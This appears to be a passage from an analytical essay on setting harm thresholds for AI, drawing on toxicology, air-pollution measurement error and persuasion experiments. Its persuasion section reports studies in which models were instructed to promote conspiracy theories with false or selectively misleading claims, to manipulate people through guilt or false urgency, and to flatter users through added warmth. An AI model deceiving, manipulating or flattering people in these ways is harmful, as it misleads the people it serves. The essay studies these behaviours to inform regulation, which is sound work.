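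Chen's reasoning closely resembles the zinc calculation with the default factor left in. He took 4 mg per liter as a hazardous level and divided it by 10 to account for differences between people, which gives 0.4 mg per liter. The law doesn't let the EPA consider costs or other factors besides risk when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, so the benefit to teeth did not count at that stage. The strict factor may still be defensible for fluoride, because a loss of intelligence would be permanent and people can get fluoride from toothpaste, whereas they have no substitute for zinc.

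EFSA took a more lenient view of fluoride in 2025. It judged the evidence of harm below 1.5 mg per liter too inconsistent to use, and set a safe level of intake of 3.3 mg a day for everyone over eight, including pregnant women. Two liters of water at the US recommended level contain 1.4 mg. The EPA appealed the ruling in January 2025 and in April announced a new review of the science.

### Hormesis and hormone disruptors

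Some toxicologists think many poisons behave a little like nutrients. Edward Calabrese of the University of Massachusetts has argued for decades that hormesis, in which low doses stimulate and high doses inhibit, is so common that regulators should assume it by default. If he is right, reducing some exposures to zero would do harm.

Regulators accept that hormesis occurs in some experiments, but they don't base limits on it. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to do so for radiation because it found the evidence unconvincing. Caution is also warranted because a stimulated response is not always a benefit. Faster cell growth can heal a wound, but it can also help a tumor grow. The effects are usually small, so it takes large studies to tell them from chance. Even if a low dose helped the average person, it could harm someone who was more sensitive or already exposed from another source.

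Laura Vandenberg and other researchers argued in 2012 that hormone-disrupting chemicals often have effects at low doses that disappear or reverse at high ones. Hormones act at tiny concentrations, and cells can respond to high concentrations by removing the receptors that detect them. A laboratory that tested only high doses could therefore declare a chemical safe at low doses that do harm, so this argument favors stricter limits. Comparing one weak AI model with one strong one could miss a similar reversal.

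EFSA's scientists accept that such curves are possible but want evidence for each substance. In the review described earlier, only 10 of 179 data sets passed every check, which suggests that reversals are not common. This evidence is not decisive, because many toxicity studies have only three or four dose groups, too few to establish a reversal even if there is one.

A regulator can also set a very strict limit without accepting a reversal. In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A, a hormone-disrupting chemical in some plastics, by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kg of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. It based the new limit on a more sensitive effect than before, an increase in certain immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute doubted that this increase amounted to harm and proposed a limit a thousand times higher than EFSA's.

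## What does measurement error do to an estimated threshold?

Anyone who estimates an AI model's capability from test scores is working with an approximation. Air pollution researchers have a similar problem. Unlike toxicologists, who give their rats a known dose, they rarely know how much pollution each person breathed. They usually take a reading from a monitor, or an estimate from a computer model, and assign it to everyone who lives nearby.

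### Classical and Berkson error

With classical error, readings scatter around the true level. The reading is W = X + U, where X is the true level and U is a random error unrelated to X. For example, a city's air-quality monitor might read above the average that residents breathe if it stands beside a busy road, or below it if it stands in a park.

With Berkson error, the true value X varies around an assigned value W, so X = W + U. Even if the monitor measures the city's average pollution exactly, some residents breathe more than the average and some less. *Exposure measurement error in time-series studies of air pollution* (2000) treats classical and Berkson error as opposite ends of a continuum.

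Both kinds of error can arise with AI. A test score that scatters around a model's true capability has classical error. A rule that treats all models trained with the same amount of computing power as equally capable introduces Berkson error.

If harm rises in a straight line with capability, Berkson error makes the estimated slope less certain but leaves it right on average, while classical error makes the slope too shallow.

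### How classical error blurs a bend

Suppose pollution does no harm up to a level of 10, and each unit above that causes 10 extra deaths per 100,000 people. Of 64 towns, most have pollution levels near the middle of the range. At each true level, a quarter of the monitors read 2 units too low, half are right, and a quarter read 2 units too high.

| Level | Towns truly at this level | Extra deaths at this true level | Towns with this reading | Average extra deaths in those towns |
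|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 12 | 16 | 20 | 15 | 13.3 |
| 14 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 26.7 |
| 16 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 40 |

Of the 20 towns with a reading of 10, four are really at 12, so a level of 10 appears to kill people even though it is harmless. Of the six towns with a reading of 14, four are really at 12, so a level of 14 appears less dangerous than it is. High readings are more often too high than too low because few towns have truly high levels.

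The sharp bend at 10 has become gradual. If a researcher fits a line that is flat at first and then rises, the best fit starts rising at about 9.4, by about 5.6 deaths per unit instead of 10.

Berkson error of the same size would also round off the corner. Towns assigned a level of 10 would average 5 extra deaths, because a quarter of them would really be at 12. But towns assigned 12 and 14 would still average the correct 20 and 40.

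### Two million simulated people

In real data nobody knows the true threshold, so researchers test their methods on simulated data. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2022), in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds in chronic risk*, simulated 100 cities with 20,000 men in each, all aged 60 at the start, and followed them for 20 years. Levels of fine particles (PM2.5) in the air were based on those of real American cities. Below a set threshold, the particles did not affect the risk of death. Above it, each extra microgram per cubic meter multiplied a man's risk of dying in a given year by a fixed hazard ratio, where 1.01 means a 1 percent increase.

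The researchers then added classical error to each city's reading and compared a statistical model with the true threshold to one with no threshold. They did this 100 times for each size of error, using a strict standard of evidence. The table shows how many times the comparison favored the threshold model when the true threshold was 8.5 micrograms.

| Hazard ratio per microgram | Error of 1 microgram | Error of 2 | Error of 4 |
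|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 99 | 71 | 37 |
| 1.02 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| 1.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The error sizes are nominal standard deviations. Because the researchers cut off errors beyond 4 micrograms in either direction, the two larger settings have actual standard deviations of about 1.8 and 2.2. The fall from 71 to 37 therefore came from a fairly small increase in error.

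The researchers made the test easier by supplying the correct threshold, 8.5. When they searched for it instead, they often placed it too low. With the largest error and a hazard ratio of 1.05, 75 of the 100 estimates were too low, 21 were correct and 4 were too high. With a hazard ratio of 1.01, 52 were too low and 21 too high. Overestimates were also frequent with the weakest effects, so estimates tend to be too low but are not reliably so.

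The estimated slope was more consistently wrong. For a threshold of 8.5 and a hazard ratio of 1.01, the 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the true hazard ratio in 42 runs with the smallest measurement error, and in 99 with each of the larger ones. With a sound method, this would happen two or three times in 100. In those runs, a researcher would have confidently reported too small a risk.

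For each combination of threshold, hazard ratio and error size, the simulation used the same set of simulated deaths in all 100 runs and changed only the readings. A chance pattern in those deaths would affect every run, so the 100 runs are not like 100 independent studies. This may explain some odd results, such as 1, 3 and 3 wins for the three error sizes when the threshold was 7 and the hazard ratio 1.01.

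All three authors worked at NERA Economic Consulting. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, paid for the work. Glasgow and colleagues declared no competing interests and said the funder had no role in the study. Their conclusion that earlier researchers may have missed a real threshold is useful to opponents of stricter air standards.

*Summary of Work Accomplished Under TCEQ Work Order 10* (Smith, Glasgow and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report to the Texas agency, shows how much the detection of a threshold depends on the standard of evidence. With a threshold of 9.5, a hazard ratio of 1.005 and an error of 2, a laxer test detected a threshold about half the time, while the strict test in the 2022 paper never detected one.

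*Effects of Classical Exposure Measurement Error on the Shape of Exposure-Disease Associations* (Keogh, Strawbridge and White, 2012), which had a different funder, the UK's Medical Research Council, found the same kind of distortion in simulated groups of 15,000 people. Classical error made risk look too high below the threshold and too low above it. With the most sensitive of the three methods tested, the chance of detecting that the curve was not a straight line fell from 84 percent without error to 27 percent when the error varied as much as the true exposure.

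When the readings are poor, failing to find a threshold is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that there is no threshold and that there is one at 8.5 with a hazard ratio of 1.01, and suppose the test never finds a threshold that isn't there. A study that finds nothing should then lower the probability of a threshold from 50 percent to 1 percent with the smallest error, but only to 39 percent with the largest. It should never raise the probability, so Rhomberg and colleagues, who blame measurement error for the straight lines in population studies, still need separate evidence that thresholds exist.

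### How large is the error in practice?

A simulation shows the effect of measurement error of a given size, so its relevance depends on how large the real errors are. Brauer, Brumm and colleagues (2002), in *Exposure Misclassification and Threshold Concentrations in Time Series Analyses of Air Pollution*, measured personal exposure to PM2.5 and sulfate in a sample of patients with lung disease. They compared it with estimates from outdoor measurements, which track exposure to sulfate much better than exposure to PM2.5. They then used the relationship between measured and estimated exposure to simulate a larger population with known personal thresholds.

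The PM2.5 threshold appeared at a lower outdoor concentration than the true personal one, while the sulfate threshold appeared in about the right place. This suggests that poor measurements shift the threshold and that good ones can largely prevent the shift. The deaths were simulated, but the measurement errors came from real people, which makes this better evidence than a simulation in which researchers choose the size of the error.

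Cakmak, Burnett and Krewski (1999), in *Methods for Detecting and Estimating Population Threshold Concentrations for Air Pollution‐Related Mortality*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They could clearly tell threshold models from straight lines despite errors in measuring exposure, although the estimated threshold became less certain as the error grew. They studied daily changes in deaths, whereas Glasgow and colleagues simulated long-term exposure, so both results can be right.

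*Estimating Particulate Matter-Mortality Dose-Response Curves and Threshold Levels* (Daniels, Dominici and colleagues, 2000) analyzed real deaths in the 20 largest US cities from 1987 to 1994. A straight line fitted best for total deaths and for deaths from heart and lung disease. For deaths from other causes, the paper estimated a threshold of 65 micrograms per cubic meter of PM10, a category that includes larger particles. This shows that a threshold can appear in real data, but the paper did not test the effect of measurement error, so it doesn't show that the estimate was accurate. The threshold model also fitted best by only a small margin, and only when the analysis used two-day averages of pollution.

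A more recent paper, *The Impact of Exposure Measurement Error on the Estimated Concentration–Response Relationship* (2022), found only a small bias for long-term PM2.5 exposure when researchers used detailed local predictions of pollution, though the estimated effect was still generally smaller than the true one. The paper therefore differs from Glasgow and colleagues mainly on the size of the distortion, and settling that would require better data on what people actually breathe.

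### What happens to a peak

Classical measurement error flattens a peak for the same reason that it blurs a bend. Some cases measured near the peak have true values on either side of it, where the outcome is worse, and they lower the average outcome there.

Error can also move the peak. Suppose the true levels follow a normal distribution with mean m, and the errors are normal too. The reliability ratio, r, is the variance of the true levels divided by the variance of the readings. It is 1 if there is no error and falls toward zero as the error grows. If the true curve is a quadratic with its peak at p, the peak appears at the reading

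m + (p − m) / r

and the curvature shrinks by a factor of r². A peak at the average level stays where it is, but a peak above the average appears too high and a peak below it appears too low. This agrees with Kuha and Temple (2003), in *Covariate measurement error in quadratic regression*, who found that the shift depends on where the true turning point lies relative to the population mean. Keogh and colleagues saw it in their simulations of a J-shaped curve, where the safest level was below average and error made it look lower still.

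The net benefit curve from the earlier example behaves much like a quadratic curve, though it isn't one. Its turning point is 4.34 and its break-even point is 7.81. Suppose the tested models have an average capability of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the test has random error with the same standard deviation. The reliability ratio is then 0.5.

| Level or score | Net benefit at this true level | Average net benefit of models with this score |
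|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 22.8 |
| 6 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| 8 | −3.2 | 20.8 |
| 10 | −50 | 13.7 |

The turning point now appears at about 5.5 and the break-even point at about 12, which is off the scale. A model whose true level is 8 does slightly more harm than good, but models that score 8 look nearly as beneficial as the best ones because most of their true levels are below 8.

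### Why a significant quadratic term does not prove a turning point

Researchers who suspect that an effect rises and then falls usually fit a quadratic,

y = a + b₁x + b₂x²

and check whether b₂ is negative and statistically significant. If it is, they report a peak at x = −b₁ / (2b₂). But a significant b₂ shows only that the curve bends, and a curve can bend without ever turning down.

Fitting a quadratic, the usual way to test for a reversal, can find one where none exists. The logarithm always rises, though ever more slowly, but a quadratic fitted to the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 peaks at about 9.7 and then falls. In his 2018 paper *Two Lines*, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn showed that in some situations this method reports a false reversal every time.

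A recent claim that workers are most creative when they use AI moderately may be an example of this. It comes from a study in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* that compared how much 188 people said they used AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, with their supervisors' ratings of their creativity. The quadratic term was significant, and rated creativity peaked at 4.5 on the AI-use scale.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the reversal was spurious. About 38 percent of the workers scored between 1 and 2, at the bottom of the scale, and fewer than 10 percent scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the light users and then leveled off. A quadratic can't level off and stay flat, so the fitted curve turned down at the top of the scale, where there were few workers. When Simonsohn left out the lightest users but kept the heavy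 users, the downturn disappeared. Heavy use may still reduce creativity, but the original study doesn't show it.

In *With or Without U?* (2010), economists Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum argue that the usual test for a U shape is flawed, and they propose a stricter one based on exact conditions for that shape. For a peak, the fitted curve must rise significantly at the lowest observed value of x and fall significantly at the highest. In one example, which a user posted on a statistics forum under the title *interpreting results of utest command*, the peak is at 2.0, well within data that run from −1.5 to 5.9. The rise at the low end is significant (p = 0.004), but the fall at the high end is not (p = 0.083). Both must be significant, so the data don't establish a peak at the customary 5 percent level.

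This test still takes its slopes from the fitted quadratic. In the logarithm example, the quadratic slopes down at 10, so with enough data the logarithm would pass. The two-lines test avoids this problem by splitting the data at a break point and fitting a straight line on each side. According to the documentation for *twolines*, software that runs the test, the two slopes must have opposite signs and each must be significant. For AI use and creativity, the test gave p = 0.81, which is no evidence of a reversal.

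Neither test corrects for measurement error. Normally distributed classical error can easily hide a real fall in a curve, though it can't make a curve that always rises appear to fall, except by chance in a small sample. In simulations by Keogh and colleagues with 15,000 people, the chance of detecting that a U-shaped curve was not a straight line dropped from 86 percent to 30 percent as error increased. With 5,000 people, it was only 40 percent even without error. A regulator who compares a few dozen AI models has far less data.

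### Two opposite mistakes in policy

In the example of the 64 towns, a regulator who relied on the fitted line would set the limit too low and worry too little about the places far above it. The line predicts that cutting pollution from 10 to 8 would save about 3 lives per 100,000 people, when it would save none. It also predicts that cutting pollution from 14 to 12 would save about 11, when it would save 20.

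A safety margin lowers the limit but does not fix the second mistake, because the estimate of harm above the limit stays the same. That estimate matters when a regulator decides how much to spend on enforcement or how strong the safeguards on the most capable models should be.

If the regulator is looking for a peak instead of the start of harm, measurement error can make the limit too high. In the net benefit example, the estimated turning point was 5.5 instead of 4.34 because the true turning point was above the average capability of the tested models. The same is likely to happen with AI if most of the models studied so far are still below the peak.

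Statisticians can correct for some of this if they know how large the error is. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes the ideal as a smaller sample in which researchers observe the true exposure. Brauer and colleagues came close to this with their patients' personal measurements. Nobody has an equivalent for AI capabilities. Repeating a test shows how much its scores vary, but it can't reveal an error that affects every run in the same way, such as poor elicitation.

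A regulator can largely avoid this problem by using the same imperfect test to set the limit and to enforce it, but only while new models resemble the old ones. In the net benefit example, models that score 5.5 have an average true capability of about 4.25, so a limit at that score would be close to the real turning point. If the average capability rises to 6 and nothing else changes, models that score 5.5 will have an average true capability of 5.75, which is well past the turning point, but they will still be allowed.

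## Does AI persuasion become harmful as it grows stronger?

Persuasion is easier to study than most of the capabilities that worry regulators, because researchers can ask people what they believe, have them talk to an AI model, and ask again. The main experiments so far have involved more than 100,000 people and leave little doubt that AI can change minds. There is much less evidence on whether people are better off afterward, which a regulator would need to know to find the point where stronger persuasion becomes harmful.

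### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI persuasion can be beneficial comes from people who believe conspiracy theories, a group many psychologists thought evidence could hardly persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for accepting it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against those reasons over three rounds of typed conversation, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

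In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about errors in the paper. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The three released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

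To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 people. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 in the second experiment's control group. The researchers also tested versions that each changed one feature of the conversation. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, and halving the length of the replies made no clear difference. But when the model was told to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the standard version's effect, so the other features may still contribute.

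The method also works on politically charged beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce belief in election fraud claims among 1,802 Republicans. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting effect, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that the method reduced belief in new theories about the attempts to kill Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk.

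Most people still leaned toward their theory afterward. In the two *Just the Facts* experiments, 17 percent and 23 percent of those who had initially leaned toward believing ended up leaning against.

### The same skill in reverse

This method doesn't require the model to be right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told models to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

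| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but a simple instruction to use only accurate claims cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the helpful one nearly intact. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15 percent of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it complied, it was only 64 percent as effective as the standard version. The remaining harmful effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or combined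 in misleading ways, which fact-checkers would have trouble catching.

Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This result reflects what GPT-5.2 tends to do, and it might still be effective at promoting conspiracy theories if someone got it to argue for them.

The three newer models in the table moved people further than GPT-4o in both directions. The comparison is rough because their participants came from a separate experiment with different tasks. Still, it gives no sign that stronger models favor either truth or falsehood.

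Two other results are more encouraging. After the harmful conversations, participants had a second conversation that corrected the false claims, and in the first experiment this left belief about 6 points lower than at the start. Outside a laboratory, though, people misled by an AI usually don't get an immediate correction. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 24 points, but when it argued for the theory, that share rose by 9 points at most. People seem to be more careful about what they tell others than about what they come to believe, so the effect of private conversations on belief may be a poor guide to how far a falsehood would spread.

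### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which a model argued for one side. The researchers compared these participants' final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

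Across all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. If that trend continues, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest ones tested would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released several months apart, differed by 3.5 points. They had different post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect.

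Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models to persuade. The most effective technique used a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best. It made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and made the small model Llama 3.1 8B at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A limit on computing power would therefore miss some highly persuasive models.

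Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a percentage point, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalized propaganda.

Persuasion and accuracy often moved in opposite directions:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
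|---|---|---|
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

With the prompt about facts and evidence, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to make more mistakes, or invent more, as they add claims. The evidence suggests that inaccuracy itself does not make them more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

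Accuracy doesn't always fall as persuasion grows, though. Among models the researchers post-trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Two models could therefore score the same on a persuasion test but do very different amounts of harm.

### AI against skilled people

Some people worry less about persuasion in general than about AI that persuades better than any person can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

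| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

Coaching let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It helped only slightly, if at all. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's messages was far more effective. Before that, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took 95 seconds. With the limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

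This does not necessarily conflict with *Just the Facts*, where replies half as long worked about as well, because those replies still contained about two thirds as many claims and the experiment was too small to detect a modest loss. Limiting speed or length is also closer to limiting a dose than limiting capability is, because the model stays the same and people get less of it at a time.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence. The same skill would presumably help a fraudulent charity, although the researchers didn't test that.

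Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims their partner made was almost unrelated to whether they thought the partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Audiences can't reliably filter out inaccurate information, at least in a fast conversation on an unfamiliar subject.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Lasting influence would probably take repeated conversations. These typically lasted 14 minutes in the study, and people who aren't being paid to take part may not want to spend that long discussing politics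 with an AI.

The AI moved opinion about 1.6 times as far per conversation as elite debaters and 2.7 times as far as ordinary people, which is striking but doesn't mark a turning point. A propagandist may gain more from the number of conversations, because a model can hold thousands at once and a debater only a few.

### Does manipulation work?

People usually consider it acceptable to persuade with reasons and evidence, but not to manipulate. Google DeepMind researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by creating false urgency or playing on guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements.

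Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal. The first was told to use manipulative techniques. The second had no such instructions and was told not to deceive people. A control group read cards that favored one side. In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of the first version's responses and 8.8 percent of the second's.

The manipulative version used more than three times as much manipulation as the other but was not clearly more effective. On public policy, both versions were more effective than the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two. The manipulative version did better on a few measures in other subjects, such as strengthening opinions people already held about an investment. Results also varied by country and subject, so a test of political persuasion in Britain may be a poor guide to financial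 advice in India.

Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while turning people against an outside group was associated with more. These are only correlations. A model might use guilt because a listener is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. In their view, an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. If so, total harm depends on both how often a model manipulates and how effectively, and a company that sets a threshold for manipulation has to decide which of the two it applies to. The study compared two prompts for one model, so it can't show whether either kind of harm grows with capability.

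### Setting a dose of warmth

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to a toxicology experiment. The researchers controlled the dose by giving people warmer or colder versions of one chatbot, instead of comparing models that companies had released.

They began with thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other distant. From these they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the warm kind of reply more likely when it is added to a model's internal activity. The model was Llama 3.1 70B. Multiplying the vector by a number, λ, sets the dose:

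steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, and at negative values it becomes colder. To check the scale, the researchers had 297 people rate conversations at settings from −1.5 to 1.5. Perceived warmth rose roughly in a straight line with λ. The most extreme settings harmed the model's other abilities more, so the main trials used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

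A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of it. In simulated tests, requests to change style shifted models with written instructions by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for models with a strong steering vector.

The researchers assigned the dose, so they avoided most of the measurement error that obscures a peak in pollution studies. But unlike milligrams, the scale has no true zero, because a λ of 0 is just one model's default manner.

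A second trial, in which people talked to the chatbot only once, brought the total to 3,534 participants. In the four-week trial, appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate warmth of λ = 0.5, but the trial tested only five levels of warmth, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A fitted curve can also create a false downturn, as happened with the creativity study described earlier. Here, though, about 400 people used each version, and the warmest one did worse than the moderate one.

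Kirk and colleagues also measured the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Warmth rose over that period, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28. Companies were therefore moving toward the level that people found most appealing, and would reach it before users had much reason to complain.

### Why the most appealing dose may not be the best one

People liked the λ = 0.5 version most, but that is not enough to show that it is the ideal dose, because the outcomes did not all follow the same curve.

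| Outcome | What happened as warmth increased |
|---|---|
| How likeable and engaging people found the chatbot | Peaked at 0.5 |
| Attachment, and the wish for AI companionship in future | Peaked at 0.5 |
| How helpful people found it | No detectable difference between warm and cold versions |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No detectable difference between warm and cold versions |
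| Belief that AI is actually conscious | Rose |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | Rose from 37 percent at −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5 |

The trial does not show that 0.5 is the best level for the user's welfare. If attachment to a chatbot is harmful, the most appealing of the five versions may be the worst, because users were also most attached to it. If attachment is harmless and sycophancy is the main problem, colder versions are better across the whole range.

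Over four weeks, the effects of warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05), so any average difference was very small. Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Averages can hide harm to a minority. About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. That estimate rests on a one-sided statistical test, and the pattern is not a medical diagnosis. The four-week study may also have been too short for serious harm to appear.

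A chatbot's warmth could add to the harm from false information. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if what it tells them is wrong, as McVerry reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). A warm and sycophantic model might therefore do more damage than its score on a political persuasion test suggests.

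### Is there a turning point?

None of these experiments identifies a point at which stronger persuasion becomes harmful. Most measured how far opinions moved, and a change of opinion can be good or bad for the person and for everyone else. The relationship-seeking trials did measure well-being, but they varied the degree of a behavioral style rather than persuasive ability, and well-being stayed flat.

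The conspiracy experiments suggest why greater strength might not produce a turning point at all. Suppose a share q of persuasive conversations moves people toward the truth by t points on average, and the rest move people away from it by f points. If a point matters equally in either direction, the net benefit per conversation is

N = q × t − (1 − q) × f

If a stronger model doubles both t and f, N also doubles but keeps the same sign, so a net benefit or a net harm grows without turning into the other. N is zero when q = f / (t + f), which is the share of honest conversations needed to break even.

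For standard GPT-4o, the share is 48 percent. It is 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 53 percent for Grok 4 and 39 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer models' greater strength did not consistently raise or lower it. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims lowered its share to 29 percent. With GPT-5.2, belief in the theory fell even when the researchers asked the model to increase it, so on these numbers even a population of only propagandists would have done no harm on average.

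For N to rise and then fall, something else has to change as models get stronger. More people with bad intentions might start using them, which would lower q. Or developers might make models more persuasive at the expense of accuracy, and there is some evidence of this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model made 5.6 factual claims per conversation in the average condition, 16 percent of them inaccurate, and 22.1 in the most persuasive conditions, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate. Accurate claims roughly tripled, from 4.7 to 15.5, while inaccurate ones rose about sevenfold, from 0.9 to 6.6.

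Suppose each accurate claim is worth 1 unit to the listener. The result then depends on how much harm an inaccurate claim does.

| Harm per inaccurate claim | Net benefit, average condition | Net benefit, most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −4.2 |

With a harm of 1, more persuasion is better. With a harm of 2, the most persuasive conditions are past the turning point, and with a harm of 3 they are also past the break-even point. This calculation is crude because people forget most claims and some errors are trivial. It shows that a turning point is plausible when developers tune a model to persuade, but not that one comes with general capability, since larger models with the same tuning were more accurate.

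How harm grows with persuasive power is also uncertain. Harm to one listener has to level off, because nobody can become more than completely convinced, but harm to a society might not. A two-point shift in the vote would not change most elections but can decide a close one, and whoever controls the most persuasive models could try to shift many votes at once.

On present evidence, whether AI persuasion helps or harms depends mostly on its purpose, since the same models moved people toward the truth or away from it about equally well. Truthfulness is a useful but incomplete safeguard, because a model can mislead with accurate facts. Greater persuasive strength increases both the help and the harm, so capping it would sacrifice large benefits. A cap strict enough to stop Gemini 3 Pro from raising belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 points would probably also stop it from lowering belief by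 25.

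## At what point does knowledge of biology become dangerous?

No ethical experiment can measure how often AI helps someone build a biological weapon. Researchers instead measure how well beginners answer hard biology questions with a model's help, how well they do harmless laboratory work, and which requests a model refuses. The results vary widely depending on the measure.

### Why help and harm draw on the same knowledge

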